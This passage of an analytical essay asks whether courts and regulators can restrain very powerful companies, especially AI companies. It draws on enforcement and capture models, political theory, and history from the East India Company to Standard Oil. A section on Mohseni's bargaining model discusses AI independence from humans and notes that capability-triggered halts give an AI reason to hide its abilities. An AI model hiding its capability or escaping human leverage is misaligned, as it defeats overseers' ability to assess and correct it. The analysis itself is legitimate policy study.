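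How firmly this conclusion follows depends on when the firm pays for subversion. In the 2001 paper, the firm invests in its power to intimidate officials before any accident happens, yet Glaeser and Shleifer compare this certain cost with the full fine, which the firm might never have to pay. A firm that pays X in advance should compare it with the cost of obeying. With that comparison, regulation and negligence in the example would both work up to a scale of 1,000, and strict liability up to 500. Regulation would lose its advantage over negligence, but the outer limit of X/C would remain. That limit is the most robust part of the model, and it matters more for a very powerful company than the order in which the regimes fail.

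### Does escape cost more for a larger firm?

These results depend on X staying the same while S grows. If X grew in proportion to S, so that X/S stayed at the 12.5 it is for a firm with S = 80, negligence would work on a firm of any size. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge in a footnote that X can grow this way when two equally strong parties contest a decision, because the parties bid up its price. They cite a view that in 1990s Russia, rival oligarchs could each bribe a judge, so they also needed the law on their side to win.

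Strong rivals therefore protect institutions only when they want opposite outcomes. Two AI companies might fight over a merger or a government contract and still work together against a safety rule that would cost them both money. A bidding war also favours the higher bidder, even if that bidder is in the wrong.

X could also fall as a company grows. In the model, a firm has to spend money to make an official's life difficult. An indispensable company may not have to, because officials who fear an interruption in supply could back off unprompted. X would then be close to zero, and almost any useful fine would be too large.

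However, the model can make large firms look harder to govern than they are, because it assumes that the cost of obeying a rule grows with the firm. Even trillion-dollar companies pay small penalties such as parking fines. If a precaution cost 0.01 per unit of activity instead of 1, regulation in the example would work up to a scale of 50,000. A giant AI company might obey a rule to report its electricity use long after it had stopped obeying orders to withdraw a product. But firms sometimes fight small cases hard to avoid setting a precedent. As Glaeser and Shleifer point out, a railroad that accepts liability for one injury invites claims over every similar one.

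### Regulators can be captured too

In the model, X is the same for judges and regulators, so regulation's advantage comes entirely from its smaller fines. Many economists would object that regulators are easier to win over than judges. In 1971 George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. His argument became known as capture theory, because a regulator is said to be captured when it comes to serve the firms it regulates.

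Sam Peltzman explains the logic in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022). Suppose a rule earns an industry $1 billion a year at the expense of 300 million consumers. Each consumer loses about $3, too little to justify learning about the rule, let alone campaigning against it. The firms know what they stand to gain and are few enough to organise.

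Courts have weaknesses too. Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, describes an "inequality of weapons" between a company with good lawyers and plenty of time, and a victim who needs money soon, often because of the injury. But he concedes that an industry might capture regulators much more than it does judges, who have no long-term relationship with the firms before them.

In the example, negligence works up to a scale of 100 when subverting a judge costs 1,000. Regulation would work up to the same scale even if subverting a regulator cost only 200, so it keeps its advantage as long as subverting a regulator costs more than a fifth as much as subverting a judge. A long relationship between a firm and its regulator could quickly erase that margin, because a firm that wins over the regulator once may escape many fines and can justify spending as much as all of them combined.

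In *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, Thomas and Thomas (2022) therefore argue that neither courts nor regulators are better in general, and that it matters more whether power is centralised and whether others can contest the decision. This fits the footnote about strong rivals. A court in which only the company can afford experts may be easier to subvert than an agency that a rival firm, a union and the press all watch closely.

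Stigler's critics think he claimed too much. Daniel Carpenter, in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, notes that established drug makers fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, although they stood to gain most from them. He also argues that a rule can benefit an industry without the industry having influenced it. A regulator knows more about an old firm than a new one and may reasonably trust it more, which gives the old firm an advantage without any lobbying. A bad decision doesn't prove capture either. Shleifer, in the same collection, blames the European Union's slow purchase of COVID-19 vaccines on officials whose narrow task was to get a low price.

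Organised industries also lose sometimes. In 1971 Peltzman worked on a White House plan to bring more competition to rail and truck freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, blocked it after truckers and their union frightened members of Congress in most districts. By 1975 Ford was president, inflation was high and Congress was soon covering billions of dollars in railroad losses. He made the same reform a priority, and it became law within five years. Peltzman concludes that politics strongly favours the status quo until it becomes too costly to defend.

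*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard of evidence. Anyone who alleges capture should give a testable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. The book also distinguishes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation or an entirely new regime would, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good. Its case studies, mostly of American agencies, found limits on industry influence in each case.

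Glaeser and Shleifer's model leaves out weak capture, because a firm in it escapes a penalty completely or not at all. A regulator facing a giant company might keep a diluted version of its rules, so the failure could be more gradual than the table suggests, and harder to notice. Stigler worried mainly about rules that keep competitors out, but a company that wants to avoid penalties would prefer what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, in which an agency weakens rules meant to protect the public. The agency might still issue fines, but they would be small enough for the company to pay without changing what it does.

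### Ability to pay

Liability is also limited by what a firm owns, which matters most for small firms. Shleifer credits John Summers and the economist Steven Shavell, who wrote in the 1980s, with identifying the problem this creates. The firm at S = 40 needs a fine of 800 under strict liability, but if it owns only 300, bankruptcy limits its loss to 300. The precaution then reduces its expected payment by only 15 but costs 40, so the firm will skip it.

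Growth makes liability work better in one respect, because a richer firm has more to lose. Shavell's argument implies that courts should become more useful as firms get richer. Glaeser and Shleifer object that the opposite happened in American history, with regulation replacing litigation as defendants grew richer.

The two arguments are compatible. A fine stops working once it exceeds either what the firm owns or what it would cost the firm to escape the fine. Small firms reach the first limit sooner and giant firms reach the second sooner, so liability should work best on firms in between. Even a company worth several trillion dollars could not compensate the victims of an accident that killed millions of people.

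### How market power and political power feed each other

Glaeser and Shleifer treat a firm's size as given, although they notice that subversion gives firms a reason to grow. A firm of size S that spends X to escape its penalties spends X/S per unit of activity. At S = 10,000 this is 0.1, while a smaller rival that obeys the rule pays 1 per unit for the precaution. The larger firm can therefore undercut its rival, gain customers and grow further, which lowers its cost of subversion per unit again.

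Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, describes a broader loop. A firm with market power can influence politics more easily because officials believe its promises. Where bribes are rare, one of the most valuable things a company can offer an official is a future job, and that offer is worth little if the company may soon collapse. Zingales observes that during the financial crisis, an offer from Citigroup was less credible than one from JPMorgan Chase. A dominant firm also needs influence more, because politicians could take away more of its profit. If that influence helps the firm block competitors, its market power grows and the loop repeats. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that turned wealth into control of Florence.

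One apparent objection is that companies spend very little on politics. Google, for example, spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales replies that influence may be cheap, because the public is badly organised and officials already know that crossing a large employer could hurt their careers. X would then be small in Glaeser and Shleifer's terms. But companies would also spend little if lobbying achieved little, so we can't tell from spending alone how much influence they have.

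Zingales therefore wants to judge corporate power by what companies obtain. He points out, for example, that Congress extended copyright whenever Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. Congress has since let them start to expire, and the first Mickey Mouse films entered the public domain in 2024. His theory has no equations and doesn't predict how large a firm must be before the loop becomes hard to stop. It is best read as an account of why S and X might not stay where a government expects them to.

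The worry goes back at least to 1932, when Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. In a passage that Zingales quotes, they described the state trying to regulate the corporation while the corporation grew steadily more powerful and made every effort to avoid regulation. They thought the corporation might become the state's equal, "possibly even superseding it as the dominant form of social organization". Neither has happened in the United States. Zingales credits political reforms, including aggressive antitrust enforcement, with making the economy less concentrated in the second half of the century. Governments have therefore interrupted the loop before, though never against a company more powerful than they were.

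Zingales looks for a balance in which neither companies nor the state can dictate to the other. A state much stronger than its firms may seize their profits, so a reform that strengthens officials against companies can go too far.

### Making penalties work again

In the model, regulation works up to a company scale of pX/C. A government can raise that limit through better detection (a higher p), a higher cost of subversion (X) or cheaper precautions (a lower C). It can also break the company up to reduce its scale (S).

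Better detection is the easiest of these to achieve, but its effect is limited. Raising the detection probability p from 0.5 to 1 only doubles the largest scale that regulation can handle, from 500 to 1,000. Companies can also make detection harder. According to Zingales, DuPont contaminated water near its West Virginia factory and delayed liability for more than 30 years by concealing information and using trade-secret law.

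X has no such ceiling. To regulate a firm with S = 10,000 in the example, a government would need an X of at least 10,000 even with perfect detection, and 20,000 if inspectors caught half of all violations. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret several American reforms of the early twentieth century as attempts to raise X. Civil service rules protected officials from the political machines that businesses used, and recall elections let voters remove judges who gave in to business pressure. Spreading a decision over several independent bodies could also raise X if the company had to subvert each one separately, but a threat to cut off a service on which the whole government relies would put pressure on all of them at once.

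The form of the legal remedy also matters. *Securing Property Rights* (Behrer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2016) models a polluter that can subvert the calculation of damages. If the victims are few and can bargain with the polluter, a right to stop the pollution works better than a right to compensation, because the polluter then has no calculation to distort. With many victims, bargaining fails and a complete ban prevents even pollution whose benefits outweigh its harm, so a rule requiring a partial reduction may be best. Another version of the paper (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer, 2016) finds an even stronger case for court orders to stop the pollution when the parties can invest in power. For a company that can outspend everyone else in court, a clear prohibition may therefore be safer than a promise to pay for harm later, provided officials will enforce it.

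Keeping strong rivals in the market limits S, and it can also make X grow with S when the rivals oppose each other. If a government split a firm with S = 1,000 into five equal parts, each would have S = 200, and regulation in the example would work again. Glaeser and Shleifer see the American campaign against the trusts partly as a defence of the courts, as well as of low prices.

But a break-up order is also a penalty, and probably hurts a company far more than any fine. A company that finds it worthwhile to escape fines will spend even more to escape a break-up. So the order has to come while the company is still small enough to be forced to obey it, which means before the ordinary penalties have visibly failed. The American precedent is discouraging because, by Glaeser and Shleifer's own account, regulation arrived several years, and possibly decades, after the growth of firms had made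 it worthwhile.

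## Political models: when the powerful have reason to obey limits

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model of enforcement, an official can impose a penalty, and a firm chooses whether to obey, pay the penalty or escape it. Political scientists have long studied a case with no such official. A president commands the police and the army, so nobody above the president can punish a breach of the constitution, yet many presidents lose elections and leave office. One explanation is that the limits on them are self-enforcing, meaning that a powerful actor respects them because others can and would make it worse off for breaking them. A company too powerful for the courts to punish would be in a similar position, so these models give some idea of when it would still obey a rule.

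### Citizens who have to resist together

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models political officials and the citizens whose rights they might violate. In his account, democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, and they do so when they expect enough citizens to resist a violation. But resisting is costly and usually pointless for anyone who does it alone, and citizens differ in what they want. Weingast therefore treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem that is hard to solve without something to organise around. A constitution can help by setting out in advance which violations everyone should resist.

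Officials can also buy some citizens off. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested this tactic in a laboratory version of Weingast's game, with a leader and two other players, A and B. The leader can take 6 points from A. The theft destroys half of them, and the leader can give B one of the remaining 3 to win B's support. The theft fails only if A and B both give up points to challenge it. If the players play once and care only about their own points, B does better by not challenging. A expects this and doesn't challenge either, so the leader keeps 2 points.

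Weingast's solution is repetition, since B might defend A today in return for A's help tomorrow. But the leader can also use repetition, by making B the next victim if B resists. Leaders in the experiment targeted players who had resisted. Even when the same people played repeatedly, leaders chose divide-and-conquer at least half the time. Beneficiaries were significantly more likely to resist when the leader couldn't tell which player had resisted before. Divide-and-conquer also became much rarer when A and B could privately signal their intentions to each other.

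Governments that face a dominant AI company could end up like A and B. If one country fined the company, it could offer neighbouring countries cheaper access to its models, and later cut off any that fined it too. The experiment suggests that governments would do better to agree on a response beforehand, although players in a laboratory risk far less than a government that might lose its main AI supplier.

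As the ruler grows stronger, resistance needs more people and becomes easier to break up. Suppose ten groups could resist. If any three can stop the ruler, he has to win over eight, but if it takes all ten, he has to win over only one. If even all ten together couldn't hurt him, the limit would be gone, and better communication among them would not restore it.

### Allies who could rebel

*The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) explains why dictators sometimes set up institutions that may constrain them. In its model, a dictator promises a share of power to the allies who keep him in office, but he governs in secret, so they can't easily tell whether he is keeping his word. Parties, legislatures and advisory councils let them check. This also helps the dictator, because allies who can see what he is doing are less likely to rebel over a false suspicion.

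The arrangement works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. If the dictator becomes so strong that a rebellion would fail, he has little reason to keep his promises. The council may then break down or keep meeting without constraining him.

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) gives another reason for a leader to accept limits, which is that they help him recruit supporters. Once supporters have helped a leader win, he is tempted not to repay them. Potential supporters foresee this, so they are hard to recruit if nobody can hold him to his promises. A leader who would fall from power if he cheated his supporters can recruit more easily, and is therefore stronger against his rivals. This reason weakens when he has no serious rivals left or no longer needs supporters.

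An AI company that has to attract investors, researchers and government customers has similar reasons to let outsiders check on it. The access Anthropic voluntarily gave METR fits this pattern. Boix and Svolik's condition suggests judging any such arrangement by what the people who rely on it could do to the company if it ended the access.

### Losing formal power and buying it back

A reform can also fail because the people who lost by it find another way to get what they want. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model a small elite and a large number of citizens. They distinguish de jure power, which political institutions allocate, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. In each period the two groups compete, with power

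$$P_{\text{elite}} = \phi_E T_E, \qquad P_{\text{citizens}} = \phi_C T_C + \omega + \eta.$$

Here *T* is what each group spends on gaining power, and φ is how much power each unit of spending adds. The term ω varies by chance, because citizens organise better at some times than at others. The term η is the advantage democracy gives citizens, and it is zero in a non-democracy. The stronger group chooses today's economic institutions and tomorrow's political system.

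The elite has more reason to spend because each member has more at stake than each worker does. Suppose 1,000 workers each produce 1 unit, and a competitive market pays them all of it. An elite of ten then represses wages, which destroys a tenth of output and leaves workers with half of what remains. Each worker loses 0.55 units, while each member of the elite gains 45.

A move to democracy raises η, and the elite responds by spending more. If η is 20 and each unit of elite spending buys 2 units of power, another 10 units of spending will cancel the reform. Acemoglu and Robinson call this invariance. It is an extreme case because it requires elite spending to work as well in a democracy as it did before, but a partial offset is likely even when a full one is not. Their example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept low-wage plantation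 labour by restricting workers' movement, taking away their vote and using violence, including lynching.

Citizens' gains last if the elite has little to gain from controlling politics, for instance because markets are competitive, or if η is so large that fighting democracy isn't worth the cost. A moderate increase in η can backfire, because it gives the elite more to fear from future democracy and so more reason to spend now. An extended version of the model, in which political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, can produce a "captured democracy", where elections continue but economic institutions still favour the elite.

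Replacing the elite with one giant company would probably make the offset stronger, because the company could not leave the spending to others and would collect the whole gain. If AI also made its lobbying and persuasion more effective, φ would rise, and a reform would need a larger η to survive. If a government gave a new AI regulator slightly more legal power, the company might mainly respond by spending more to influence the regulator. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that reforming several institutions at once can break the cycle where a single reform would not.

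### When the powerful stop needing people

In all of these models, the weaker side can do something that hurts the stronger one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this ability comes from being needed. People influence states and companies deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. They also influence them without trying, because an economy or a state that runs on human work has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This second kind is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

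Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, so consumers would lose much of their power. A state that drew most of its income from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster competitors that did not, and the winners could spend their profits on shaping policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food, land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be enough to weaken a regulator or a legislature.

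The argument is about incentives, but other things also keep a state representative. Norway has stayed democratic while earning a great deal from oil, which needs few workers. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs people to staff its ministries, police and army.

The number of people needed also affects how easily a plot can fail. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a plan to defy the courts collapses if any participant refuses, and each participant refuses independently with probability 5%. With *n* participants, the chance that someone stops it is

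$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

The plot's chance of failure is 99.4% with 100 participants and about 23% with five. If AI let the plotters replace 95 of the 100 people, they would probably succeed instead of almost certainly failing.

Refusals are rarely independent, because people share bosses, news sources and fears. The table compares independent refusals with two correlated cases, all with an average refusal rate of 5%. In the partly correlated case, half of all plots alarm nobody, and in the other half each participant refuses with probability 10%. In the fully correlated case, either everyone refuses or nobody does.

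| Participants, and refusals needed to stop the plot | Independent | Partly correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, one refusal | 99.4% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 people, one refusal | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 people, ten refusals | 3% | 27% | 5% |

When one refusal is enough to stop a plot, correlation between people's decisions removes most of the protection that comes from having many people who could refuse, because several refuse the same plot while nobody refuses another. When a plot can survive a few refusals, correlation can help by making people refuse together, as Weingast's citizens are trying to do. Officials who can each block a decision alone should therefore be as independent of one another as possible, while people who can succeed only as a crowd need a way to coordinate.

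Copies of one AI model would probably give very similar answers, so a hundred copies might stop a plot only slightly more often than one would. But developers could train the model to refuse more often than people do. A model that refused 90% of the time would stop more plots than the five people in the table. Plotters can also choose whom to involve. If they found people who each refuse 1% of the time, a hundred of them would stop the plot only 63% of the time.

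### A bargaining model of unequal capability

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, puts the dependence argument into mathematical form. People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People need a share *x*ₕ to be as well off as they were before AI, and this share falls as AI makes resources more productive. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. The loss that people could inflict on the AI if bargaining failed is γ, measured as a fraction of the AI's maximum output. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them better off than before only if

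$$x_h < (1-\theta) + \gamma.$$

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only 20% of them. If the AI could keep 70% of its productivity without people, their cooperation is worth 30% of its output, and a good deal is possible as long as maintaining human labour and infrastructure takes less than that. If it could keep 90%, cooperation is worth only 10%, so people would also have to be able to destroy more than another 10%. Once the AI is fully independent, people's only leverage is the threat of destruction.

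The AI's capability does not appear in the inequality because a more capable AI gains more from cooperation but can also produce more alone, and these effects cancel out. Capability still matters in the model because Mohseni assumes that it makes AI more independent and people's threats relatively smaller. If people can destroy only a fixed amount, a hundredfold rise in the AI's output makes their threat one hundredth as large relative to that output.

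A good deal may be possible without being the one that people get. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will pay people only what it takes to keep them cooperating, which may leave them worse off than before AI. And if they have no leverage at all, they depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni writes α for the weight that the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal, and shows that a fully independent AI needs

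$$\alpha \ge \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H},$$

where κ is the AI's capability and *b*ₕ (written *b*_H in the formula) is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. If *x*ₕ is 0.2, the required weight is at least 24% when κ is 1 and 97% when κ is 100. The percentages depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 100% in any fixed units if the AI's appetite for resources keeps growing relative to people's needs. An AI with a goal that it could satisfy would not have to care so much.

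The model shows what follows if AI becomes more independent, bargains better, has less to fear from people and can harm them more. Mohseni assumes these trends rather than deriving them. For example, if new kinds of work keep appearing that only people can do, AI could remain dependent on them.

### From AI systems to companies

Mohseni also considers the case in which AI remains a tool. The people who control the AI then take its place in the model, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. For a company, θ would be the share of its output it could produce without the public's labour and cooperation, and γ would be the losses that courts, regulators and police could impose on it.

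On this reading, the model suggests that a company's independence is a better warning sign than its size. Amazon is enormous, but it can't run without its staff. A much smaller company that ran on its own AI, chips and power stations could be harder to restrain. The model also gives a reason to distrust a growing company's promises, because a company that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. An agreement about future conduct is most likely to hold if the public secures it before losing its leverage. Mohseni points out that such an agreement must bind a party that may later outthink its enforcers.

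Mohseni shows that a rule that halts any AI found to be highly capable gives every highly capable AI a reason to hide its ability, even one that means no harm, if hiding it is easy enough. A law that restricted companies above some level of capability would give them the same reason to look weaker than they are.

Other parts of the result apply less well to companies. Mohseni asks whether people are better off than before AI. A company could make everyone richer while ignoring every court order, so an institution can fail even where the inequality holds. The model also understates the threat of prison for a company's leaders, because γ measures losses relative to output. Those leaders may also want less than an AI with limitless goals would. Finally, people within a company disagree with one another, while most of Mohseni's results treat each side as a single actor.

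### Legitimacy, rivals and physical bottlenecks

Critics of the dependence argument can point out that people obey institutions for reasons other than force or need. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, cite evidence that people are more likely to comply with legal rules they believe treat them fairly. In their own account, ordinary people can uphold the law without a central enforcer by refusing to deal with rule-breakers or by damaging their reputations. This requires a shared standard of what counts as a breach, set by an institution clearly, openly and for everyone. A company that openly defied a respected court might therefore lose customers, staff and the cooperation of officials all at once.

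Much of this pressure still works by withholding something the company needs, so it would weaken as the company became more independent. The belief within the company that courts are legitimate might last longer. An executive who obeys a court because it seems right might continue to do so even when the company no longer needs the public. In Mohseni's terms, this is a form of care, and outsiders would have to hope that the next executive shared it.

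Rivals can also restrain a company, and they give a leader the reason Myerson describes for keeping promises. But in Mohseni's model, competition among AI systems for human cooperation raises people's share to at most the value of what they contribute, 1 − θ, which falls to zero as the AI becomes independent. Competition among the people who supply the AI weakens their position. If a company can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up no better off than it would be without a deal. Countries competing to host the same data centre could lose their leverage this way, even though the company has to build it somewhere.

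Physical bottlenecks, such as advanced chips and electricity, are the strongest reply for now, because a government that controls one can threaten even a company that no longer fears fines. But the leverage belongs to whoever controls the bottleneck. In an example Mohseni computed, a small group that controls what the AI needs stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else has to rely much earlier on the AI's care or that group's goodwill. Chip controls could therefore keep an AI company in check and still leave the public dependent on a chipmaker or a foreign government. They would also stop working if robots could build and supply the company's data centres without outside help.

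Institutions may also grow stronger in response to a powerful opponent. In a later model by Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), a state and its society can both invest in power. States develop the greatest capacity when they keep competing with society, rather than dominating it as despotic states do. Which kind of state emerges depends on how evenly matched the two sides are at the start. If the same holds between states and companies, a company that gained power slowly might lead governments to build better courts and regulators, while one that pulled far ahead within a year might never face serious opposition.

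## Historical cases: chartered trading companies and American trusts

Companies have outgrown the institutions around them before. The English East India Company raised an army and came to rule most of India, and Parliament replaced it only 85 years after rescuing it. In the United States, railroads and trusts (groups of firms under common control) overwhelmed the courts in the late nineteenth century, until regulation and antitrust law partly caught up. The trusts had ordinary kinds of power (money and political influence) in larger amounts. The East India Company also had hard power, which no large company has today.

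### A company with an army

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its charters let it make treaties, administer justice and wage war. Phillips and Sharman call such bodies company-states in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (2020). They belonged to private investors and sought profit, but they held powers of government such as raising armies and collecting taxes. European rulers could seldom afford to send forces across oceans themselves, so they let merchants do it.

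The company eventually became larger, relative to its home government, than any firm is today. The historian William Dalrymple describes its rise and fall in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. By the end of the eighteenth century it spent about £8.5 million a year in Britain, a quarter of what the British government spent. Amazon's worldwide sales, by comparison, are about a tenth of US federal spending. The gap is partly because governments did much less then. Customs duties on the company's imports once supplied a tenth of the British exchequer's revenue, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The company's own income came increasingly from taxing land in India.

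Dalrymple puts the East India Company's army at about 200,000 men in 1803, roughly twice the size of the British Army. An 1856 gazetteer reproduced on The Victorian Web counts 249,399 in 1845, 235,684 of them Indian. By the mid-1850s the company governed two-thirds of the subcontinent, and Phillips and Sharman estimate that it came to rule a fifth of the world's population.

### How Parliament took control

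The company was buying political influence long before it had an empire. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) recounts that in 1693 the company was discovered to be paying £1,200 a year to prominent members of Parliament (MPs) and ministers, and that a parliamentary investigation found it guilty of bribery and insider trading. Later it could rely on MPs who owned its shares. Dalrymple says about 40% of MPs did, while Marcuzzi and Terzi, citing an earlier book of his, say nearly a quarter. On either figure, many of the people who could punish the company would have lost money by doing so.

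By 1772 the East India Company had conquered Bengal, India's richest province, and was running out of money. A famine, made worse by the company's negligence, had killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people. A banking crisis then made lenders reluctant to extend more credit, and the directors asked the government for help. Parliament agreed because British public credit had come to depend heavily on the company's stock. In return, Parliament gained its first real say in how the company governed.

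| Date | What Parliament did | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general and council for Bengal and provided for a royal court in Calcutta | Its monopoly, its army and the daily work of government |
| 1784 | Passed the India Act, which let ministers direct the company's political and military decisions through a Board of Control | Its trade, its profits and most appointments |
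| 1788–1795 | Tried Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, by impeachment, and acquitted him | All its existing powers |
| 1813 | Renewed the charter but ended the monopoly on trade with India | The monopoly on trade with China, and the government of its territories |
| 1833 | Ended the China monopoly and closed the company's trading business | The government of its territories on the Crown's behalf, and a guaranteed dividend |
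| 1858 | Transferred its territories and armies to the Crown | A legal existence until 1874 |

A stronger bill than the India Act had failed in 1783. It would have put a council appointed by the ministry in charge of the company's affairs. The company argued that its Indian territories were its own legal property, although the state had spent an enormous sum defending them. The House of Lords rejected the bill and the ministry fell. Marcuzzi and Terzi present this as a victory for the company, but the company might not have won without King George III, who had let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for the bill as an enemy.

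Even the law that did pass did little to slow the company's expansion. The India Act declared schemes of conquest contrary to the nation's wishes, but the company fought Mysore until 1799, the Marathas until 1818 and the Sikhs until 1849. Letters took months to reach India, so a governor could start a war before London heard of it. Ministers had gained control of the company, but they did not always restrain it because they came to want some of these conquests themselves.

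Punishing an individual proved just as hard. The MP Edmund Burke prosecuted Hastings for corruption and cruelty but lost after seven years. The trial cost Hastings much of his fortune, but the company then gave him a pension. The trial may still have deterred later governors.

Parliament had the most leverage when the company needed something from it. In 1773 the company needed cash, and from 1793 it needed a new charter every twenty years. Before the 1813 renewal, merchants in other British ports campaigned against the monopoly because they wanted to trade with India themselves. Glaeser and Shleifer's model suggests that rivals like these, who want the opposite outcome from the company, can protect an institution. In 1833 Parliament also guaranteed shareholders a dividend to compensate them for the loss of the company's trade, and Indian taxpayers funded it.

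In 1857 soldiers of the East India Company's Bengal Army rebelled, and Indian rulers and thousands of civilians joined them. Hundreds of thousands of people died. Parliament ended company rule the following year. Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude that states tended to rein in company-states only once the consequences of doing nothing were hard to ignore. Ministers had a reason to wait, since weakening the company might have helped a foreign competitor. The charter renewals of 1813 and 1833 are partial exceptions, because the expiring charters forced Parliament to decide without a disaster on the scale of 1857.

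The rebellion also exposed a military weakness. Nearly 95% of the company's troops in 1845 were Indian, and it could rule only as long as most of them obeyed. A company with automated weapons would not face the risk of mutiny, but someone could hack the weapons.

### Why company-states disappeared

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, shows that a company-state could also collapse without its government ever bringing it under control. In the seventeenth century it had the strongest navy in Asian waters. By the late eighteenth century, its governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. The company undermined its own government's attempts at reconciliation with Portugal. Dutch merchants and politicians often came from the same families, and attempts at reform failed. But for most of the eighteenth century, governing its territories cost the company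 more than it earned from trade. It was effectively bankrupt when the Dutch state nationalised it in 1795.

Phillips and Sharman find the same problem elsewhere. As company-states conquered more land, they had to pay for larger armies and more administrators, and wars between European powers spread to their territories. Meanwhile, their home states grew stronger. Governments learned to recruit salaried officials by examination and to fight and govern overseas without a company's help. On this account, company-states could thrive only while their home states were relatively weak, so Parliament's laws resulted partly from the British state's growing strength.

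Some rulers had made the opposite mistake and kept their companies too weak. French kings promised investors a monopoly, control of management and security for their capital, and broke every promise. The shares became so unattractive that nobles could buy them instead of paying fines. England and the Netherlands attracted private money because they gave their companies real independence, which later made those companies hard to control.

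European governments tried to revive the company-state in the late nineteenth century, mostly with poor results. Phillips and Sharman count the British South Africa Company among the loss-making failures, but it still took over a country. Fair Observer's *Corporate power from armies and cannons to AI* describes how its private army conquered what became Rhodesia and how its charter let it run its own police and courts.

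### Railroads, trusts and the American courts

Some American railroads and trusts were larger than the governments that were supposed to police them, though they had no empires. In 1888 Charles Eliot, the president of Harvard, observed that a fairly small Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts. Glaeser and Shleifer, who quote him, also collect evidence of how such companies escaped the law.

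Some of the companies' influence came from bribery. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, each bought judges and legislators who issued orders against the other side. The contest ended in the New York legislature, where Gould won by bribing more members and paying them more than Vanderbilt did. According to Henry Demarest Lloyd's 1894 exposé, Standard Oil bribed and intimidated witnesses, put pressure on judges, and stole evidence.

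Political machines, the party organisations that controlled nominations, often decided who became a judge. In New York, William Tweed's machine put Albert Cardozo on the state's Supreme Court, where he pardoned or dismissed several hundred criminals who might be useful to it. In St. Louis, a machine mistakenly nominated an honest prosecutor, Joseph Folk. When he began to convict officials of both parties, the machine's leaders planned to tempt him with future rewards or threaten him, have detectives look into his past, and pay witnesses to leave town.

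Companies did not always need to break the law, because it often favoured them. In 1866 a New York court ruled that a railroad that had caused a fire was liable only for the house next to it, and not for the others that burned down. The court reasoned that full liability could be more than any private fortune could pay, and so treated the size of the harm as a reason not to compensate the other victims.

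By 1900, industrial accidents killed about 35,000 people a year. The economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor, whom Glaeser and Shleifer cite, estimate that the families of workers killed on the job received an average of eight months' pay. In about 40% of cases the family received nothing.

These figures are better evidence that the system failed workers than that anyone bribed a judge. A family had to prove that the employer was negligent, and it lost if the victim or a fellow worker had also been careless. An honest judge applying these rules would have awarded many families nothing. Glaeser and Shleifer believe that pressure from manufacturers helped shape the rules. If so, removing corrupt judges would not have been enough; legislators also had to change the law.

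### From the Interstate Commerce Act to the break-up of Standard Oil

Massachusetts and other states set up railroad commissions first. Congress followed in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Act, which created a federal commission to oversee the railroads. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates, and Congress gave it that power only in 1906. That year Congress also passed laws on food, medicines and meat inspection. Many states later replaced lawsuits over workplace injuries with compensation that employers had to pay regardless of fault.

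Antitrust law took about as long to become effective. Congress passed the Sherman Act against trusts in 1890, but five years later the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a company that controlled nearly all American sugar refining. The journalist Ida Tarbell's reports on Standard Oil then outraged the public, which gave President Theodore Roosevelt an opening to act against the company. The government called 444 witnesses, and in 1911 the Supreme Court approved breaking up the company into more than 30 smaller ones, according to Prospect.

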